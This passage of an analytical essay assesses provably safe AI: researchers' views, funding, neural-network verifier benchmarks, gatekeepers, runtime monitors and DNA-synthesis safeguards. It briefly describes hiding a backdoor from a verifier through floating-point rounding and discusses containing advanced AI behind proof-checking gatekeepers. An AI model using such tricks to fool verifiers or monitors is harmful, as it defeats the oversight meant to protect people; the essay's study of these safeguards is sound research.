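"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) has seventeen authors, at least five of whom made their careers in formal methods or close to it: Sanjit Seshia, Clark Barrett, Alessandro Abate, Joseph Halpern and Jeannette Wing. Their support suggests that some eminent researchers who understand proofs do not think the approach is hopeless.

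Seshia, at Berkeley, has been working since at least 2016 on how to verify systems that learn. He and his colleagues identified five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling the learning system, making the solvers fast enough, and designing systems to be correct from the beginning. They thought formal methods could do a lot for trustworthy AI, but only if the methods advanced in several areas. A sceptic could have listed much the same challenges. Seshia and Hatfield-Dodds apparently differ in how much progress they expect, which is harder to settle than a disagreement about what proofs can do today.

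Barrett, at Stanford, builds automatic solvers, and in 2017 he helped adapt one to prove properties of small neural networks designed to avoid aircraft collisions. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, he describes a dramatic improvement in techniques and tools over two decades. He also reports that many non-experts have become more willing to learn formal methods, which suggests that their reluctance had been an obstacle. He sees an opportunity to improve the security and reliability of "all kinds of digital systems". Someone could share this optimism about computers without believing that anyone can model a hospital.

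Wing, at Columbia, worked for many years on formal specification. She published *Trustworthy AI* in 2021 and wrote there that the pursuit of responsible AI "raises the ante" for people who work on formal methods. In traditional verification, the task is to show that a model M of a system has a property P. For a system that has learned from data, Wing adds the data D, so the task becomes showing that D and M together guarantee P:

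D, M ⊨ P

Here ⊨ means that P holds whenever what is on its left holds. D has to describe the data the system will meet in future as well as the data it learned from, and P will often be a statement about probability. Wing was setting her colleagues a research problem and did not claim they could already solve it.

Abate, at Oxford, verifies systems that combine software, physical processes and chance. Halpern, at Cornell, is known for his work on the logic of knowledge and causation, and in 2022 he, Sander Beckers and Hana Chockler published a formal definition of harm. Abate, Halpern and Barrett have expertise that corresponds quite closely to different parts of the framework. Abate knows about world models, Halpern about harm, which a safety specification might have to define, and Barrett about verifiers. Each could have good reason to think his own part achievable while relying on the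 others for theirs. Their combined support is therefore weaker than if each had separately judged that the whole would work.

Another author, Christian Szegedy, trained as a mathematician and worked on deep learning at Google. In 2013 he led the research showing that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier badly mislabel it, and he later worked on getting neural networks to turn ordinary mathematics into formal proofs. He co-wrote the proposal even though he knew from his own research how unreliable neural networks can be.

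Gagandeep Singh, the Illinois professor who wrote the 2025 position paper with Chawla, knows the problems with neural networks at least as well. As a doctoral student in Zurich, he developed methods for certifying them with sound overapproximations. He has since built a research group on proving things about learned systems, while Dougherty, who also knows how such proofs work, expects little from proofs about networks. Their disagreement can't be due to either lacking the relevant training. Singh has also supervised students in both subjects. *Provably reliable machine learning systems* (Ugare, 2025), a dissertation from his department, lists machine learning and formal methods as its keywords. Funders who wanted advisers with both kinds of training could therefore find young researchers as well as professors.

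Koen Holtman, a systems architect, has written proofs about idealised agents that would not resist being switched off. But he used the term "formal methods" very broadly. Writing in 2021 from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, he compared the hope that mathematical analysis would make software safer with what it had done for bridges. He observed that many of the papers there analysed learning algorithms mathematically, as people had done since AI began. By his definition, AI researchers had never neglected formal methods. His support adds little to Singh's, because a theorem about how well a learning algorithm performs on average is very different from a proof that a particular action is safe.

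Kathleen Fisher and Byron Cook have both seen proofs work on real software. Fisher set up HACMS, the DARPA programme that tested seL4 in a helicopter. Cook leads automated reasoning at Amazon Web Services and earlier, at Microsoft, helped build Terminator, a tool that can prove that many practical programs finish. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, they explain how formal methods could protect critical infrastructure from attackers who use AI, and discuss a "great software rewrite". They also discuss Amazon's automated reasoning checks for AI agents, which are closer to a gatekeeper. But most of what they recommend would be worth doing even if nobody built a more dangerous AI system, because ordinary criminals exploit the same faults.

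### Who stays and who leaves

Counting the people on each side would be misleading, because people's opinions affect where they work. Suppose 200 people have trained in both fields, and 100 favour provably safe AI and 100 doubt it. Of those in favour, 80 keep working on proofs and 20 move to AI companies. Of the doubters, 40 stay and 60 move. A survey of people still working on proofs would find two-thirds in favour, and a survey at the AI companies would find three-quarters against. Neither survey would show that the whole group is evenly split, even though each would be accurate about the people it reached.

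The researchers discussed here divide in much this way. Shah and Kumar moved to AI safety at DeepMind, and Hatfield-Dodds works at Anthropic. Seshia, Barrett, Abate and Singh still do research on verification. Dougherty is harder to place, having stayed with formal methods but rejected one of their most ambitious uses.

The researchers' conclusions match their employers' interests, though that doesn't make anyone's argument wrong. AI companies would have to pay for the proofs if governments required them, and university verification groups would get much of the money if funders supported the idea.

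A list of co-authors has its own selection bias, because people who disagree with a paper don't sign it. Hatfield-Dodds publicly explained why he had declined, and others may have declined quietly, so the seventeen signatures don't show unanimous support. The 2024 paper's framework is also broad enough that someone who expects only modest progress along its scale of verifiers could sign in good conscience.

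A fairer test would be to ask students the same precise question before and after they learned verification, such as whether anyone will prove within ten years that a DNA synthesiser cannot make any pathogen on a given list. A control group who took a different course would show how much the news had shifted opinion. If the verification students became more hopeful than the control group, that would support the training explanation's claim about what better-informed funders would do, and if they became more doubtful, it would support the feasibility explanation.

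### Opinions from before AI could write proofs

Shah's objection dates from 2020 and Dougherty's estimate from 2021, when producing verified software still took years of expert work. By 2026 some specialists were saying that it no longer did. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one formal methods specialist using a fleet of AI agents to do the kind of work that had previously taken expert teams years. A proof checker examined every mathematical claim, and the specialist measured the costs and kept permanent logs of the errors. The paper concludes that verification becomes essential to productivity when AI does the work, because AI can produce far more code and mathematics than anyone could review, and an automatic checker shows which results are safe to use.

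The specialist does not claim that the experience is typical or that other researchers could repeat it. An expert can tell when a theorem states the wrong thing, but someone without that training might accept it because its proof passed the checker. The project is good evidence that AI can multiply an expert's output, but much weaker evidence that AI can replace the expert.

Making proofs easier to produce also addresses only part of Hatfield-Dodds's case. It helps close the gap he described between the specification and the implementation, but does far less about the other two gaps. He could consistently accept every claim about proofs getting easier and remain sceptical. The change weakens the objections from 2020 and 2021 more, to the extent that they relied on proofs being laborious.

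Dougherty's 2021 question was about careers. If AI writes the proofs, formal verification becomes more practical, but people have less reason to spend ten years learning to write proofs by hand. Advice against the career could therefore turn out to be right because the technology succeeded, so the 2021 estimate can't be read directly as a judgement on provably safe AI.

Omohundro, a supporter who relies on AI, agrees in his reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that replacing current technology with provably safe versions will be very challenging. He says it may involve "great hardship and loss of life".

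### From experts to funders

The feasibility explanation also holds only if the sceptics' opinions reached the people who made decisions about funding and careers. The one good example is Shah's objection, which 80,000 Hours linked to in its later profile of the career, but 80,000 Hours was not deciding on grants.

Hatfield-Dodds's opinion has no comparable history. Even if a funder had asked him, he would presumably have recommended spending something on the research. Open Philanthropy's modest grants are consistent with that advice but aren't evidence that anyone gave it.

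The supporters' influence is much easier to trace. Dalrymple ran the ARIA programme, and Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in 2026. The second version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* divides the programme into two technical areas. In one, ARIA makes long-term bets on the theory and infrastructure that AI-enabled formal methods would need. In the other, it pays teams to apply existing tools to important practical problems. ARIA hopes that AI could eventually be trusted with work that a person now has to oversee at every step.

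Keystone's money comes from a 2026 ARIA call for cybersecurity proposals. In the call, ARIA says that formal methods have been too slow and have required too much expertise to apply widely, that AI is good at the searching involved, and that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Tegmark and Omohundro made the same argument in 2023 for trusting only the proof checker. The call therefore includes at least one of the advocates' main arguments, but applies it to secure software rather than to the behaviour of AI systems in the world. ARIA may have narrowed its aims because of objections like Hatfield-Dodds's, or because AI was making cyberattacks a more pressing problem.

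*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* asks philanthropic funders for something similar. It urges them to increase the number of formal methods experts available to protect computer systems, help each expert secure more critical systems, and make unfamiliar software easier for an expert to secure. It suggests an international fellowship in AI safety through formal methods, an "FM MATS", that would train many people quickly. The fellowship would come close to remedying a lack of training, but among researchers rather than funders. Funders could pay for it without learning to write proofs, provided they trusted someone who could write them.

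## Whether anything useful can be proved about a large neural network

Hatfield-Dodds's first argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a model with a few billion weights, which he considers very small, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Singh and Chawla think that formal methods can prove safety properties of trained models, guide training and help explain what a model is doing. Both sides can point to real results, because how much anyone can prove depends heavily on the network and the property.

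### Bounds and cases

Many networks consist of layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To verify a network, one chooses a region of inputs and a property that the output should have. For example, the region could be every picture that differs from a particular photograph by at most a slight change to each pixel, and the property could be that the network still labels the picture as a stop sign. The verifier has to show that the property holds for every input in the region, or find one that breaks it.

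Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between 0 and 1:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose the aim is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that takes the least computation works out the range of possible values one layer at a time. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. This means y lies between 0 and 2. The bound is sound but too loose to prove the property, because it includes the case where h1 and h2 are both 1, which would require x1 to be 1 and 0 at the same time.

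The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, then h1 is 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and is always below 1.5.

A solver needs to split a unit only if it is undecided, meaning on for some inputs in the region and off for others. With n undecided units there may be 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver that treats every ReLU as an either-or choice may end up trying all of them.

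Tighter bounds can avoid much of this. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying that line to both units gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which proves the property without any splitting. The method works because it tracks how each unit depends on the inputs, which the simple ranges do not. The leading verifiers use such bounds and split units only where the bounds are inconclusive.

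### What worst-case hardness implies

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents another way to put off splitting. The solver keeps a tentative value for every variable, even if some values contradict each other, and repairs the contradictions one at a time. When it has to split a unit, it creates two problems, one with the unit on and one with it off (*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, 2019). Katz and colleagues tested the solver on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

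Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here a solution is a counterexample, an input that breaks the property being verified, and checking it takes one run of the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The proof turns a type of logic puzzle into a network. Each input value stands for a true-or-false variable, small groups of ReLUs act as logical operations, and a set of input values breaks the property exactly when it solves the puzzle.

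Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no verifier can quickly reach a correct verdict on every ReLU network. But the networks people actually train may not be among the slow ones. Engineers regularly solve NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design. The ACAS Xu problems originally took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished, but by 2026 three verifiers could solve all 186 of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem. A verifier that is allowed to answer "unknown" can also be both fast and sound.

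If NP differs from coNP, as most specialists expect, the theorem also implies that some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof. A counterexample is short because it is a single input, but a proof that there are none has to cover the whole region of inputs, which may be enormous. This consequence is less familiar but more troubling for provably safe AI, because Tegmark and Omohundro count on a powerful AI to find the proofs, and no AI could find a short proof that doesn't exist. Trained networks may be more regular than the ones in the theorem, but nobody knows how short their proofs could be.

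### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives a fair idea of the state of the art. Eight teams took part in 2025 and eleven in 2026, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. It found counterexamples for 1,182 of them.

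The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings get the right label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turning advice follows set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label alone | 123 | 0 | 77 |
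| Power grid models | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions stay close to the grid's limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes leave the label alone | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Pixel changes leave the label alone | 18 | 0 | 0 |

ARIA cites this competition for its claim that formal methods apply to AI systems with more than 100 million parameters. The only network of that size in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, supports the claim, but the evidence consists of 18 problems about particular pictures. Some of these problems allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values, and others to just one pixel. Proving that a network will give a picture the same label after such changes is much less than proving that an AI system is safe.

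The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of their 200 problems, partly because the people who set the problems had removed the ones that a basic method could solve. Transformers also multiply internal values by one another, which makes it harder to find tight bounds. For ReLU networks, the number of undecided units matters a great deal. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed problems in which they had rewritten a network to compute exactly the same outputs with more undecided units, which made the same property harder to prove.

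Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then loses a lot of accuracy, and the guarantee is still fairly modest. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, used the latest methods to train classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. One of them labelled 84 per cent of the test pictures correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers get more than 95 per cent right. For 66 per cent of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network labelled only 57 per cent of the pictures correctly, and only 35 per cent could be verified.

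The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to worries about chatbots. Some of the sentences are medical queries, and others ask whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a much smaller network then classifies. The verifier takes the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence, and tries to prove that the small network labels every point in the box correctly. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, the network mislabels at least one point. Some of those failures may be harmless, since a box also contains points that match no sentence anyone could type. Even where the proof succeeds, a new rewording could fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

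Verifiers can also be wrong. One of them, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 of the vision transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. That could be a breakthrough, but the problem setters had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool could score well without anyone noticing. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition. Another tool, SobolBox, tests many sample inputs and concentrates on those that give extreme outputs. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", yet it got full marks on two sets of problems. The competition does not yet require verifiers to produce a proof that a separate program could check, though the organisers hope to require this eventually. Until then, users have to trust the whole verifier, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to have to trust only a few hundred lines of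 code.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. They knew the subject well and could draw on published methods, but they nearly matched the winner, which was built on years of research. A shortage of people who can build verifiers is therefore becoming less of an obstacle. But Vibecheck did even worse than the winner on the vision transformers, proving 111 of the 200 properties, which suggests that the remaining difficulty comes more from the problems themselves than from writing the software.

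### Rounding errors

Many verifiers treat the numbers in a network as real numbers, with unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round off the rest. Hatfield-Dodds says that conclusions about real numbers are therefore "completely irrelevant" to actual models. For some networks he would be right. Consider

y = ReLU((x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000)

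where x lies between 0 and 1. In real arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier could easily prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. The computer rounds x + 100,000,000 back to 100,000,000, and y is always 0.

Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident in training, but someone could build one on purpose. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor in a network from a verifier that was exact in theory. A verifier can also make rounding errors in its own calculations. Katz and colleagues, for example, used floating-point arithmetic in their solver for speed.

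The competition's organisers have faced the same problem. They used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small margin, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could find a counterexample to a slightly looser version of it, and both would be marked correct. In 2026 they required the input to meet the limits exactly and ran every counterexample in the same software environment. If the output then missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the verdict on an input very close to the boundary can still depend on how the computer does the calculation.

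"Completely irrelevant" is too strong for most networks, because their rounding errors are tiny and matter only near a boundary. A careful verifier can also round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the range it reports includes the errors. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to stay sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, though it relies on graphics processors for larger networks. This is harder for large language models because they run on many graphics processors, which may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. A proof would have to allow for every order the hardware might use, and the extra allowance would grow with each layer.

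### Transformers and compact proofs

The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one of the usual components with a simpler one. The models labelled about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Applying the same proof methods to a current language model looks hopeless, so some researchers have tried to shorten the proofs by using knowledge of how a model works.

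One of them is Jason Gross, the proof assistant specialist who mentored the MATS stream on provably safe AI. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number from a short list, and proved lower bounds on how often the models were right. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that takes about 17 million runs, and each number added to the list multiplies the runs by 64.

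A shorter proof starts from an explanation of how the model works, which is that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The prover shows that the weights roughly do this, calculates the most that the rest of the weights could change the result, and counts the lists for which the answer must still be right. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights with no apparent structure, which produces many small errors. Many of these cancel out in practice, but a proof has to assume that they all push in the same direction, and the assumed errors compound through the calculation.

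Most of the competition's image problems cover only images close to a single picture. Gross and colleagues' bounds cover every possible list, which is the kind of coverage a safety guarantee would need. But their task has a correct answer that anyone can define in a line of mathematics, whereas nobody has a formula for a harmless reply or a complete explanation of how a large language model works.

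*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related idea to a much larger model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The method tries to certify that GPT-2 will predict the same next token (a word or part of a word) if the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, it succeeded for 20 of 50 prompts.

The method multiplies its estimate of the error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent of the prompts, but some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no wrong certificates in tests on a total of 150 prompts across GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is a good test result, but it doesn't prove that the method is sound. Even if all 150 prompts had received certificates, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, by the same reasoning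 as for the self-driving car's million miles.

The certificates would be of little use for safety even if they were all correct. Replacing one word with another normally changes the numbers by much more than 0.002, so the certified region around a prompt probably contains no other prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 4 × 10³⁷ different prompts of eight tokens. Ruling out a dangerous reply to any of them would require a proof that covers the whole set, because there are far too many to certify one at a time. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore still holds for large language models, although it was never true of small networks.

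### Proposals that leave the large model alone

Advocates can accept all this, because much of provably safe AI does not need proofs about a large model's weights. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the aim as containing a highly advanced AI while still getting useful information from it, without trying to control its goals or thoughts. The verifier checks only the model's output. Hatfield-Dodds knew this and objected separately to the other proposals. But a funder who turned down guaranteed safe AI solely because of the difficulty of proving things about a large model's weights would have misread the proposal.

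The reply works best where people can verify the output itself. To check the translation from C to Rust, for example, the verifier needs only the two programs, so the model's size makes no difference. The same goes for a plan for running an electrical grid, provided someone has written down the grid's limits and modelled the grid well enough.

A large model could also design a small neural network for a particular job. The drone controller in the competition has 275 parameters, and α,β-CROWN either proved its stability or found a counterexample in all 80 problems. Existing methods for verifying networks would be directly useful to guaranteed safe AI in such cases, even though they can't verify the large model that designed the small one.

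The reply does not help proposals that concern the large model itself. Singh and Chawla want to prove safety properties of trained models, which remains far out of reach for frontier language models. Proving that a model has no hidden goals is also far out of reach, and would first require defining a goal in terms of weights. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what a safe reply is, so checking outputs cannot prove chatbots safe either.

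Proofs can cover only part of the safety of self-driving cars, one of the main examples in the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. A verifier could prove that a braking plan is safe if there is a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, but a neural network has to decide from the camera picture whether there is one. The competition includes an object detector, a much reduced version of YOLO that takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. For 66 of 72 problems, α,β-CROWN proved that the network would still detect an object after small changes to the picture. Those proofs apply only to objects the network has already detected, so they give no assurance about a pedestrian it missed. Nobody has the mathematical definition of a pedestrian needed to prove that the network will miss none.

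## Whether an AI system's actions can be proved safe in the world

In the main proposal for provably safe AI, the AI system supplies a proof with each action, and a gatekeeper checks it. The proposal leaves the large model's weights alone. A heater is about the simplest thing one could control this way, but it is enough to show where most of the disagreement lies.

### A gatekeeper for a heater

Suppose an AI system controls the temperature T of a tank of liquid. Every minute it chooses a number u, the degrees to add (or to remove, if u is negative). Draughts and other outside influences change the temperature by a further amount w, which the engineers believe always lies between −1 and 1. Their world model is therefore

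next temperature = T + u + w, with w anywhere in [−1, 1]

and their safety specification is that the temperature must be at most 50.

With the tank at 47, the AI system proposes u = 3. The worst case is 47 + 3 + 1 = 51, so no proof of safety exists and the gatekeeper refuses the action. The AI system then proposes u = 1. The worst case is now 49, the proof is a line of arithmetic, and the gatekeeper lets the action through.

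But suppose the engineers have overlooked a faulty valve that occasionally lets in hot water, so w can reach 4. The tank can then get to 47 + 1 + 4 = 52. The proof is valid and the gatekeeper works correctly, but the model is wrong about w.

Other mistakes would have the same effect. If the thermometer reads 47 when the tank is really at 49, the approved action can take it to 51. The guarantee also depends on the heater adding one degree when the controller asks for one, on 50 being a low enough limit, and on the AI system having no second heater that bypasses the gatekeeper. A proof checker can't test any of these assumptions, because it is given only the formula.

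The engineers could widen the range of w to [−4, 4], which covers the valve. At 47, the gatekeeper would then allow only actions that cool the tank by at least one degree. If the cooler can remove at most three degrees a minute, the tank could still warm by one degree a minute at full cooling, reaching 50 after three minutes and 51 after four. The engineers can therefore guarantee safety for only three minutes. If w could reach 10, they could not guarantee even one minute. A model that allows for every real disturbance can be too loose to prove anything useful, and critics call such a model vacuous.

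A short guarantee can still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. Three minutes might be enough time to drain a tank, but not to land an aircraft that is halfway across an ocean.

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, describes a more flexible arrangement in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A simple backup controller takes over whenever the next couple of steps could put the system in a state from which the backup couldn't rescue it. The verifier then has to look only a short way ahead. But this requires a backup that can always rescue the system from any state within those limits, and no such backup exists for a tank that disturbances can heat by four degrees when its cooling can remove only three.

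### Whether any world model is good enough

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed written criticism of the world model. Dickson argues that proofs about AI in the physical world will only ever concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it. A proof also requires data on the starting conditions, which nobody can collect in enough detail for something like a human body. He adds that such proofs would be worth so much money that, if they were remotely practical, someone would already be selling a drone that comes with one.

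Dickson's objection holds against the boldest claims for proof. In his 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, explains that nobody could certify that a model of the world includes everything that matters, because they would have to compare it with a formal description of the world, which would be another model. Testing can narrow the gap between the model and the world, but some conditions arise only after deployment, and an adequate model may become inadequate as the world changes. A guarantee about the world that depends on no assumptions is therefore impossible in principle.

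Ammann accepts that the guarantee is about the model rather than the world, but replies that a sound overapproximation, meaning a model that includes everything the real system could do, is enough. This also answers much of the worry about not knowing the starting conditions exactly. In the tank example, the proof for u = 1 still holds if the engineers know only that T starts between 46 and 47.

Her example of a good abstraction is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to simulate, and the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players. But as Ammann says, this abstraction has no certified error bound, so it isn't a sound overapproximation. The robot can misjudge some returns and still win a match, but a gatekeeper that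 wrongly passed even one dangerous action in a hundred would be a poor one.

Ammann's second line of defence is a runtime monitor like the ones proposed for self-driving cars. For the tank, the monitor can calculate w after each step by subtracting T and u from the new temperature. Suppose the tank goes from 45 to 48 after the controller adds one degree. Then w was 2, which the original model ruled out. The tank is still within its limit, so the backup has time to cool it. Monitoring works when the model's first errors are small, as in this case. But if the first error is a disturbance of 4 when the tank is at 47, the monitor will raise the alarm at 52, when the tank is already over its limit.

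Hatfield-Dodds was unpersuaded, and in the comments on Ammann's post he called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations are feasible without being vacuous. He thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee.

The remark about monitoring is mostly a complaint about the word "guarantee". The proof depends on the model, so it makes sense to keep checking the model. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI and sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, called the name a misnomer. The claim about overapproximations is a real disagreement, and the tank example suggests that the answer will vary with how much outside influences can do compared with how much the controller can correct. If the cooler can remove three degrees, the engineers can guarantee safety for as long as the model holds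 when outside influences can add one degree, but not when they can add four. Hatfield-Dodds wanted to see a working demonstration rather than more papers, and one person pointed out in reply that ARIA was already funding projects that should provide a test.

Engineers who cannot write down the range of w may be able to learn it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which AI systems learn world models with measurable error. That is encouraging, but a model can have a tiny average error and still miss the one event that matters. If the faulty valve opens once in a thousand minutes, a model that never predicts the opening is right 99.9 per cent of the time and still fails more than once a day. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and similarly concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show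 that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans very reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate model of it. But an attacker needs to know only enough for one plan to work, whereas the gatekeeper's model has to be right about every action it lets through. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret, while Dalrymple and colleagues want a model that people can audit.

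Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, and explicit assumptions are easier to challenge. But different approaches rely on different assumptions, so one can reveal a problem that another misses. Someone who ran the tank for a week would probably have seen the valve open about ten times, which no amount of work on the proof would have revealed. This is a good reason to test the world model as well as use it in proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues would agree.

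For guarantees that are conditional on a model, then, the objection is mostly about the limits of present tools. Engineers can bound what happens in a tank but not yet what happens in a human body.

### What the advocates proposed for DNA synthesis

The argument about biology is confused because the two sides disagree about what has been proposed. In their bioterrorism example, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and that DNA synthesis machines would also need a proof of safety.

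Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine must prove that a sequence will not hurt anyone. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he called that a request for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he thought the proof would also require quantum chemistry. Dickson read the proposal in much the same way. He argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, leading researchers were simulating 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life.

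Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic way to determine which sequences are safe for humans. They had assumed that the machine would make only sequences on a list of allowed ones, which a biosafety board might draw up.

This is a different technical problem. Comparing an order with a list takes a few lines of code, which a programmer could prove correct without knowing any biology. The remaining difficulty is that somebody could open the machine and bypass the check. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, or destroy dangerous materials inside it. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger these defences to disable machines.

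Hatfield-Dodds's reading was natural. The words "provably safe for humans" suggest a claim about people, and the passage they appear in does not mention an approved list. The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because it contains both kinds of proposal. In one place they suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In another, they describe an AI "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence is below a conservative bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

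Blocking certain pathogens is hard because most of the building blocks of proteins have several codes in DNA, so an enormous number of different sequences produce the same protein. A machine that refused only exact matches would be easy to evade. One that refused everything similar would need a definition of "similar", and a biologist would have to show that no dangerous variant fell outside it. The approved list avoids this problem but is no help to a scientist who wants to make something new, which is often why people order DNA. The board would have to judge each new sequence, and it would face the same biological question that Hatfield-Dodds said nobody could answer. It could use ordinary expert judgement, but then the proof would show only that the machine obeys the board, not that the board's decisions are right.

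Ammann defends a version between these two. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she says, it is enough to model every pairing of a protein the virus can make with a protein on the surface of human cells, and find that none could let the virus in. Each model would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, rather than a body. Because the test is a sound overapproximation, it would also reject some harmless things, including useful gene therapies.

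She would follow this with a more elaborate scheme. Laboratories would prepare antibodies against every protein that could help something enter cells. Machines would not make any of these proteins for which no antibody worked, and a monitoring network would check the environment for the others. Ammann says this is beyond current capabilities.

Her test is an improvement on simulating a whole body, and Dickson's argument does not address it. The test would still require a sound bound on whether two proteins interact, which even a good prediction does not provide. It also covers only one route to harm. A sequence that lets ordinary bacteria produce a toxin would need a separate test, and so would a virus that attacks wheat.

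Hatfield-Dodds was therefore right that nobody can prove an arbitrary sequence harmless, which is far beyond present tools. But his argument does not apply to a machine that makes only approved sequences. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a forum post defending the approach, proposes a similarly modest guarantee that every DNA order has been screened for possible misuse. A funder who rejected all work on synthesis machines because sequences cannot be proved harmless would have rejected the feasible version too.

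### Safety in conversation and other open settings

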